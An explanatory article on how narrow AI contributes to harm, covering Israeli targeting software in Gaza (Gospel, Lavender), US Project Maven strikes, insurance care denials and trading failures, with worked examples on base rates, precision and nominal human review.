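# How narrow AI causes serious harm: target selection in war, health insurance denials and trading failures

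## How can software with no general intelligence do serious harm?

Narrow AI, also called weak AI, is software that is built for one limited task and cannot reason across subjects. Armies use it to pick out people and buildings to attack, health insurers use it to predict how much care a patient will need, and trading firms use it to send orders to stock exchanges faster than any person could. In all three fields it has contributed to serious harm, including deaths, lost medical care and losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The programs didn't need to understand war, illness or money, because organizations had already arranged for consequential actions to follow from the names, numbers or orders the programs produced.

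### Narrow AI, strong AI and ordinary code

Strong AI means AI with general ability at or above the human level across most intellectual tasks. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and used "weak AI" for the thesis that it only simulates one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains. The later usage concerns what a system can do, regardless of whether it has a mind. Strong AI in this later sense is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and there are several proposed standards for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

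Narrow and general AI differ in degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were objecting to an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues that sorted systems only into narrow and general. Breadth is also separate from skill. The Morris scheme rates AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as a "virtuoso" at a narrow task.

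Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, handle many kinds of task, so they are not really "narrow". *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes early military products built on them, which their makers presented as all-purpose assistants that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. The researchers worry about this breadth because users will try such a tool on jobs nobody has tested it for. A narrow program is easier to test, so in this one respect narrowness is an advantage.

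Some of the software that has done the most damage barely qualifies as AI. Engineers make these programs in two ways. They can write the rules by hand, such as "sell if the price falls below this level." Or they can use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit many past examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Software that helps people make decisions has relied on hand-built decision trees since the 1970s, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace a recent shift to training on data. They also argue that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another.

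The best-known cases involve different kinds of software. Israeli intelligence officers say Lavender used machine learning to score people in Gaza as suspected fighters, though the army disputes their description. nH Predict, a tool used by US insurers, estimates how long a new patient will need care, based on the records of past patients. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $400 million in 2012 through ordinary code that did not learn from data. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition of AI that includes the ability to learn from data, so Knight's software was not AI by that definition. Its output still reached the outside world in much the same way as that of the other two systems.

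### From data to action

Narrow AI causes harm through a series of steps, all designed by people. The first is collecting data: phone records and surveillance in war, diagnoses and past treatment in insurance, and prices in a market. The data can be wrong, sparse or drawn from a different setting. Probasco and colleagues point out that enemies hide and deceive, some better than others. An army's records will therefore be skewed towards those who hide badly. They also warn that a model trained in one setting can fail in another. For example, a model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany.

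The program then scores each record or applies a rule to it. A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case for action. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more true cases, so whoever sets it is choosing which mistakes to prefer. A manager who wants a longer list can lower the threshold without changing the model. Trading software often produces an instruction directly, without a score. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, defines an algorithm in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) as any computerised set of rules that by itself determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity.

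The output then either goes to a person for approval or takes effect without one. Software that recommends an action and leaves a person to accept or reject it is called a decision-support system. In a market, software can send orders far faster than anyone can read them, so at least one check must also be automatic, such as a pre-trade limit that blocks any order above a set size or value before it reaches the market.

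The organization then strikes a house or refuses prior authorization, which is an insurer's agreement before treatment to pay for it. Much of the argument over insurers' software concerns Medicare Advantage, the US health plans for older and disabled people that private insurers run and the government largely funds. Within those plans, the argument centres on post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay.

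The chain ends with a way to correct errors, and this is where the fields differ most. A patient can appeal against a refusal, but the appeal may take weeks, and the patient may have needed the care during that time. A trading firm can stop a faulty program but usually cannot undo the trades it has already made. Nobody can appeal against an air strike. Weak correction can also hide errors, because an organization learns of its errors partly from the people who contest them. If few people do, its records may show hardly any errors even when the system makes many.

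### Four sources of harm

The most familiar source of harm is error. The software flags the wrong person, misses the right one, or runs code that nobody meant to switch on.

Software can also do harm while working exactly as designed, either because its goal is harmful or because someone uses a harmless output in a harmful way. For example, a model might predict, with perfect accuracy, the median number of days that patients with a given injury spend in a nursing home. By definition, about half of those patients will need longer. An insurer that stopped paying on the predicted day would cut them all off early, and improving the model would not help them.

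Software that reduces the work behind each decision can do harm by increasing the total number of mistakes, even if it is more accurate than people. Suppose analysts working by hand pick out 100 cases a year for some drastic action and get 90 of them right. If software raises the output to 10,000 cases and the share of correct choices to 95%, the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 500. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the 9,500 correct actions achieve, and on whether anyone would have thought them worth taking when each took more work. Probasco and colleagues write that institutions that expect a tool to save time and staff put pressure on commanders to "do more with less", which leads to hasty decisions.

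Finally, several systems can interact to produce a result that none would produce alone. If many trading programs sell when prices fall, one program's sales can lower the price enough to trigger the next, even though every program works as its owner intended. A test of any single program might show nothing wrong.

Real cases usually mix these sources, so critics and defenders of a system often argue about different ones. If an army or an insurer responds to a complaint about volume with a figure for accuracy, it hasn't addressed the complaint. Better models reduce error but don't fix a bad goal, and they may increase the volume if they make people more willing to use the software.

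### Why an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Accuracy figures are easy to misread even when error is the only concern. The base rate is the share of all cases that really belong to the category sought. Sensitivity is the share of those true cases that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all the other cases that it flags by mistake. Someone on the list of flagged people will care most about precision, the share of flagged cases that the system has flagged correctly. It follows from the other quantities:

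precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The part before the division sign counts the correct flags, and the part after it counts all flags, right and wrong.

A hypothetical clinic gives 10,000 people a blood test for a condition that 1 person in 100 has. The test is right 95% of the time for both ill and healthy people, so its sensitivity is 95% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

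| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 people flagged, 95 are ill, so the test's precision is about 16%. Roughly five out of six flagged people are healthy, even though the test performs exactly as advertised. Healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so a low error rate among the healthy produces far more flags than a high detection rate among the ill.

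In a group where 20% have the condition, the same test's precision rises to about 83%. Conversely, a system that did well on a short list of strong suspects can do badly on a whole population with no change to its code. Raising the threshold improves precision but misses more ill people. If a stricter cut-off reduced the false-positive rate to 1% and sensitivity to 70%, precision in the original group would rise to about 41%, but the clinic would miss 30 of the 100 ill people instead of 5. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a test that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99% of the people in the table.

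When an organization reports that its system is "90% accurate", the meaning depends on which quantity it measured. Precision is also harder to work out in war, because nobody has a reliable count of the fighters in a population. Without a base rate, the only way to learn the precision of a list is to sample the people on it and find out how many are fighters.

### In, on and out of the loop

When people worry about such errors, organizations often respond that a person checks the output. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system needs no further intervention once someone has switched it on.

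The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the US military's own versions of these terms. They depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A guided missile that steers itself to a target a person chose still counts as human in the loop. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, so one human choice can cover several engagements.

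Military targeting usually has a human in the loop. However, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. US health insurance also puts a human in the loop, since a clinician ordinarily has to review any refusal made on medical grounds. In trading, the human is mostly on the loop. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, trading firms must have an effective kill switch, which withdraws unexecuted orders at once. Some firms require a trader to authorise orders first, but ESMA still classes this as algorithmic trading because a computer has already set the order's terms.

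Having a person involved guarantees little, and Kahn (2025) warns in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that it can create "a false sense of security". The main reason is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Someone may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. This can also lead to deaths where relying on the machine is safer. Kahn notes that F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following a machine's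 advice to the degree that its accuracy justifies.

In the blood test example, a doctor who confirms all 590 flags leaves precision at 16%. If the doctor instead rejects 80% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the correct ones, precision rises sharply, but slightly more than half of the confirmed flags are still wrong. Judgement of that quality takes time, and a reviewer with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, while one with 960 has 30 seconds. Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. If the file holds only a signature, an outsider cannot tell nominal review from a careful check.

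## What happened when the Israeli army used software to find targets in Gaza?

The Israeli army used software in Gaza to suggest buildings to bomb, pick out suspected fighters, alert officers when those people were at home, and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. The army and its critics agree that people approved the strikes but disagree about how much checking came first. Intelligence officers say that in the early weeks of the war, confirming a name could take 20 seconds, while the army says an analyst had to examine every target independently.

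The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters in its count. A month earlier, Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted an estimate of about 70,000 deaths.

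Most of the testimony about the software is anonymous, because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed the tools without access to them, using official statements, news reports and material that the army had put online, apparently by mistake.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that his analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call quoted the remark in a November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which also counted the targets the army struck in five wars. The last column below shows each count divided by the number of days.

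| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023 (first 35 days) | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

By Kochavi's figures, the army produced targets 730 times as fast as before, but it struck them only three or four times as fast as in 2014 or 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that Kochavi's comparison measures how fast targets were nominated and doesn't directly measure strikes or deaths.

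The faster supply still mattered, because the army had run out of targets before. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021, a pace of 100 to 200 strikes a day had left the air force with no targets of military value. In 2023 it kept up a much faster pace for five weeks. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that software refilled the target list when it ran low.

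### What each program does

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other sites as targets. It looks for signs of military use in intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. The army trained one image-recognition program to find a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. According to a former officer, such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to a "target bank" of approved locations.

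The suggestions include tunnels and rocket launchers, the family homes of suspected fighters, and what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army hit power targets to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said that every such attack had a legitimate military target.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a later investigation for +972 and Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said the Lavender program gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Engineers first gave the program data on known members. It found features that those people shared, then looked for the same features in everyone else. Reported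 examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phones or addresses, and being named in Hamas files. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target.

Human Rights Watch believes the method is "positive-unlabelled learning", based on a presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. In this method, the program is trained on examples of known members but has no confirmed examples of civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled and could be a civilian or an undiscovered member, so the training data alone cannot show how often the program mistakes one for the other. War also changes what the features mean, because families who flee change address, lose phones and borrow them from relatives, all of which can make a civilian look more like a suspect.

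Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, usually the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. The program follows a phone, which the targeted person may not have with them. A soldier in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary about the bombing, described a strike on an apartment after the targeted man had gone out and left his phone behind. His two young daughters were at home, and both died, according to the soldier's account in *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). The target may also leave between the alert and the strike. One of Abraham's sources recalled an alert at 8 p.m. and a strike at 3 a.m. The man had moved his family elsewhere by then, but two other families with children were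 in the building.

The last piece of software estimates how many civilians are in a house. It starts with the number of people who lived there before the war and reduces it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seem to have left, judging by mobile phones. If half have gone, the program counts five people in a house that used to hold ten. This method misses children without phones and anyone whose phone battery is flat. A soldier told the Washington Post that in one campaign against about 50 buildings, the system marked a building green when its estimated occupancy was 25% or less, and it could then go to a commander for a decision.

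The program would miscount the people in some houses even with a perfect count of phones. Suppose ten houses each held ten people, and 80 of the 100 residents have left. The program assigns two people to each house. If the remaining 20 are all sheltering in the same house, the total is right, but the figure for that house is ten times too low. Abraham's sources described a strike on a house where several families were hiding together without the army's knowledge.

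The army was still using the method in 2025, according to two intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*. They said the army's tables marked an area of Khan Younis, a city in southern Gaza, as green, meaning at most 20% of residents remained, when many more were clearly there. In May 2025 a strike in the city hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, killing nine of her ten children and fatally injuring her husband. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. The software's estimate for that house is not publicly known.

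### How closely did people check the names?

Adding a target to the bank used to be slow because analysts had to confirm it with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Abraham's sources said this changed for junior suspects about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

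A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He only had to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. "I had zero added value as a human," he said. The 20 seconds covered only this confirmation, and an assessment of likely civilian deaths came afterwards. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian, and B. said the most common error occurred when a fighter had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

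The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and reported that practice varied more. Vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Two sources said that at the start of the war the army began requiring one piece of human-derived intelligence for a Lavender name instead of two. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. Former senior officers said that reports to top commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm.

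The army rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that the army used no AI system to predict whether someone was a terrorist (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). In a fuller public statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must examine the basis of any suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The army told the Post that, if anything, the tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate.

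All the accounts describe decision-support systems, and Human Rights Watch agrees that none of the tools is an autonomous weapon. The army says that Lavender is not a list of people cleared for attack. That may be true of its official status even if, as the officers claim, they treated it as one.

The army's account conflicts with other evidence on two points. First, its denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. The denial could be accurate if that tool was not Lavender, but it would then leave out a very similar program. Second, the army and the officers disagree about whether the checks took place. The army mostly cites its directives, which require independent examination, while the officers describe what they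 did. The directives are weak evidence that exhausted staff under pressure carried out those examinations.

The officers' evidence has limits too. In its October 2026 response to *NAZA*, the army said that the film's 24 witnesses generally knew only the early, intelligence stage of a process that also involves planners, legal advisers and commanders, as JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some had taken part in final authorisation, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* fairly objects that the witnesses speak about different subjects, so not all 24 support any one claim. The evidence that checks on Lavender's names weakened is stronger, because +972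 and the Washington Post both found it. The evidence that 20 seconds was normal across the army is weaker, because the figure comes mainly from B. and the Post's range starts at three minutes.

### What does an error rate of 10% mean?

The 10% comes from a sample that intelligence staff checked by hand. Lavender had already flagged everyone in the sample, so the 90% is an estimate of the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged. It doesn't measure how many fighters the program missed. The checkers belonged to the organization that wanted to use the system, and no outsider audited their work.

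If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. This is approximate. If the sample had 400 names, for instance, the true error rate could easily be between 7% and 13% through chance alone, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. These figures are not death counts, and the army has not said how many of the people on the list it attacked.

A program would have to be very selective to achieve an error rate of 10%. Since nearly everyone in Gaza is a civilian, 3,700 mistakes would mean wrongly flagging fewer than 2 civilians in every 1,000. A small increase in the share of civilians flagged, perhaps because more people were changing phones and moving house, would add thousands of names.

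B. also said that superiors were constantly shouting for more targets, and that on days when no target scored high enough, his unit lowered the threshold and attacked. Lowering the threshold usually reduces precision, so a sample taken at one threshold can't establish how precise the system is at another.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a correct match. According to Abraham, the sample was checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers as well as fighters. A source who had worked with Lavender's training team said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, the program began to flag police and civil defence workers. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) gives the example of a model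 that looks for men of fighting age with a link to anyone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Its matches could be accurate and still be weak evidence that someone was a lawful target.

If a fifth of the 33,300 "correct" names belonged to people with civilian jobs, the list would contain about 10,400 non-fighters, an error rate of 28%, even with the same software and sample.

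A rough comparison with Hamas's estimated membership also suggests that the program used a broad definition. +972 Magazine reported that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, fewer than the 33,300 correct names that 90% precision implies. Islamic Jihad's members would account for part of the gap. But unless the program found nearly every member of both groups, either its definition was wider than the one behind the estimate or its precision was below 90%.

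Even when Lavender is right about a man, the army might follow the wrong phone or bomb his house after he has left. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets. Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* that the army says it does assess the results of its strikes and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. The army has not published the share of strikes on suspected fighters that killed the intended person, the figure that would come closest to settling the argument about accuracy.

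### What did commanders decide?

Commanders, not Lavender's scores, determined who was important enough to kill, how many bystanders could die, where to attack and with what weapon. They changed the rules before the army adopted Lavender's lists.

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* summarises an investigation based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews. The investigation traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack, which let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes on low-ranking fighters even if a strike risked killing up to 20 civilians. On Abraham's timeline, general approval to use Lavender's lists came about two weeks later.

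Abraham's sources said the army could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior suspect in the first weeks. B. said the limit dropped to five after the first week, which made it difficult to attack a man whose whole family was at home, and then rose again. For senior commanders the sources described much higher limits, including about 300 civilians in the strike on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, on 17 October 2023. These limits were far higher than earlier ones. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable number was one civilian for a high-level target. An American general involved in the war against Islamic State said the US limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

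The army acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds but disputes what they meant. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the army says it assessed this separately for each strike. In its response to *NAZA*, it said the thresholds determined which cases had to go to a more senior commander, who could refuse, and were never permission to kill a set number of people. The film gives a threshold of 200 for a senior commander. The army said that this threshold had never existed and that the actual ones were "much lower", but it did not specify them, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026). The army also denied one witness's claim that commanders had approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, and the film offers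 no other support for that claim.

In practice the two meanings could be hard to tell apart. If an officer may approve anything below a threshold and routinely does so, the threshold works as an allowance, whatever the directive calls it. One of +972's sources said "Collateral Damage 5" meant that the unit could strike every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. Another, who had served in earlier operations, said that a strike on a house with the same rating would not always have been approved when he served. Records of how often officers refused strikes below the threshold would help show whether it worked as an allowance.

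The army also deliberately attacked people at home. The sources said that suspects were easier to find there than during military activity, because Israel's surveillance system could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house. They also said that Hamas puts its fighters and tunnels among civilians, which the army gives as a main reason for civilian deaths. But they said that in these strikes, there was usually no military activity in the house.

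Commanders then chose the bomb. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive ones, and that these often destroyed the whole building. In the April 2024 statement, the army replied that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft computers let trained pilots drop unguided bombs accurately. This does not fully answer the officers' complaint, because an accurate unguided bomb can still bring down a house with a family inside.

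### Did the software or the policy drive the death toll?

The argument that software drove the deaths rests on the number of targets it could supply. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that leaders already intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means by filling the target list and making a vast bombardment look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. An order to target every junior member would have had little effect if analysts could identify only a few dozen people. B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives and did not know who they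 were.

Software may also have made the decisions easier to live with. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". This was partly a defence of the software, and a serious one, because angry people choosing targets by hand might have made worse mistakes. But his account also suggests that the software removed some of the reluctance that might have slowed the killing.

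Others blame the army's rules rather than the software. "The problem isn't with the AI," the technology writer Brian Merchant says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, where he argues that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted. The National (2024) quotes a similar view, that if things are going wrong it is because people "have the wrong rules". Netanyahu's reported reply to his chief of staff, that he didn't care about targets and that the army should bring down buildings, supports this view. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. Gospel may have suggested some of these, but the policy of hitting such buildings, often for their effect on civilians according to the sources, dated back to at least 2014.

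The timeline in the testimony also complicates the case against Lavender. One officer told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only for the first week or two of the war. Others said that the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and added everyone on them to the tracking systems a few weeks later. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but if the first officer is right, much of that bombing happened before officers could adopt the lists without further checks.

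The army's defenders dispute that the software raised the toll. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Washington Post that the faster Israel finds enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. That is possible in principle, but this war had lasted 14 months when the Post published his remark. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

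Strikes on junior suspects at home probably required both the software and the new rules. Under the rules of 2014, the army would have had permission to bomb few of these homes, even with thousands of names from the software. The new rules allowed it to kill junior members, but without the software it could not have identified or found most of them.

The program for estimating civilian deaths shows most clearly how the two combined. If ten civilians lived in a house before the war and the limit is five, a strike would exceed the limit on the pre-war count. But if the program estimates that 80% of the neighbourhood has left, it lowers the count to two, and the strike falls within the limit even if all ten are still inside. The sources in +972's 2025 report said that this let the army approve more strikes while claiming to respect proportionality. They blamed the mass killing of civilians on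 the army's lenient policy, not on a mistake.

It is unknown how many of the dead were killed in strikes that began with one of these programs. Abraham cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. This fits the officers' account of attacks on homes, but the figures do not show how the army chose each house, and Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army had used the tools. The army's target files could show which names and buildings came from software, who checked them and what figure for civilian deaths the commander saw.

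## What part did AI play in US strikes that killed civilians?

US forces use a set of AI tools called Project Maven to find targets and plan strikes quickly. In Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the attack that followed killed two men who, according to a survivor, were farm workers on their way home. In Iran in February 2026, US missiles killed more than 100 children at a school that a military database still listed as part of a naval base. People had failed to correct the database, but officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say some staff also relied on Maven to catch such errors.

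### From an image to a strike

*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) dates Project Maven to April 2017, when the Pentagon set out to apply AI to targeting and logistics. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and the software company Palantir replaced it.

Maven has two main parts. One is computer vision software, which contractors trained on large numbers of drone and satellite images to pick out objects such as vehicles in new footage. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data on one map. Katrina Manson, a journalist whose 2026 book is the source of much that is publicly known about Maven, calls it "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

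An operator who sees a detection on Maven's map can turn it into a proposed target and send it to military leaders. Maven can also suggest targets, help rank them, and calculate the munitions and fuel a strike would need. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers have traditionally checked a target before a commander approved it and a crew launched the weapon. The military calls the whole sequence the "kill chain". Maven is used after people have gathered the intelligence and before the final reviews, so it is a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

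A target can also enter Maven without AI detecting it. Albergotti reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the military's AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases usually come from lists that analysts have built over decades.

Maven is no longer purely narrow AI, because it reportedly includes Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran war differ. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, which would have given it a much larger part in the decisions. By May 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a legal battle over the limits the company wanted to place on military use of its models.

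The public figures for Maven's accuracy predate the Iran war, and the software may have improved a lot since. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times later cited, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. It is unclear whether the 60% refers to sensitivity or precision, and low precision would usually be more dangerous for civilians.

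A program's confidence score may not indicate its accuracy either. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. A general blamed the training data.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old man called Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that most US surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off his right arm.

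The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but it never released the results.

On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A vehicle detector can't tell who is inside or why they are driving past a raid, so the commander had to judge that. But without the detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. Of the US cases described here, AI led most directly to an attack in this one, although the evidence for Maven's role comes from a single book.

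In most strikes, outsiders can't tell whether AI played any part, and sometimes the military can't either. One night in February 2024, US forces carried out 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and an official later said that Maven had helped to choose targets. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military acknowledged that it had probably killed him and sent his family a condolence letter. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military could not say whether anyone had used AI for that strike.

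### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Shabibi looked for an effect across many strikes instead of one, in an article published jointly in November 2026 by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war. Maven arrived in December 2017 at an air base in Somalia used by US special forces fighting the armed group al-Shabaab. Engineers had trained its programs on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

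The analysis compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per 100 strikes and the last column are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
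| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 times |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from there being more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine.

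Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so more strikes would be expected if it worked as intended. But US strikes had already surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. President Donald Trump had also loosened the rules that year by declaring part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, the changes also moved approval away from the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes.

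The timing of the rule change also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The "before" period includes more than a year under the strict rules and several months under the loose ones, while the "after" period was entirely under the loose rules, so some of the difference would probably have appeared without any AI. It would be fairer to start the "before" period at the rule change, but that would leave even fewer strikes to count.

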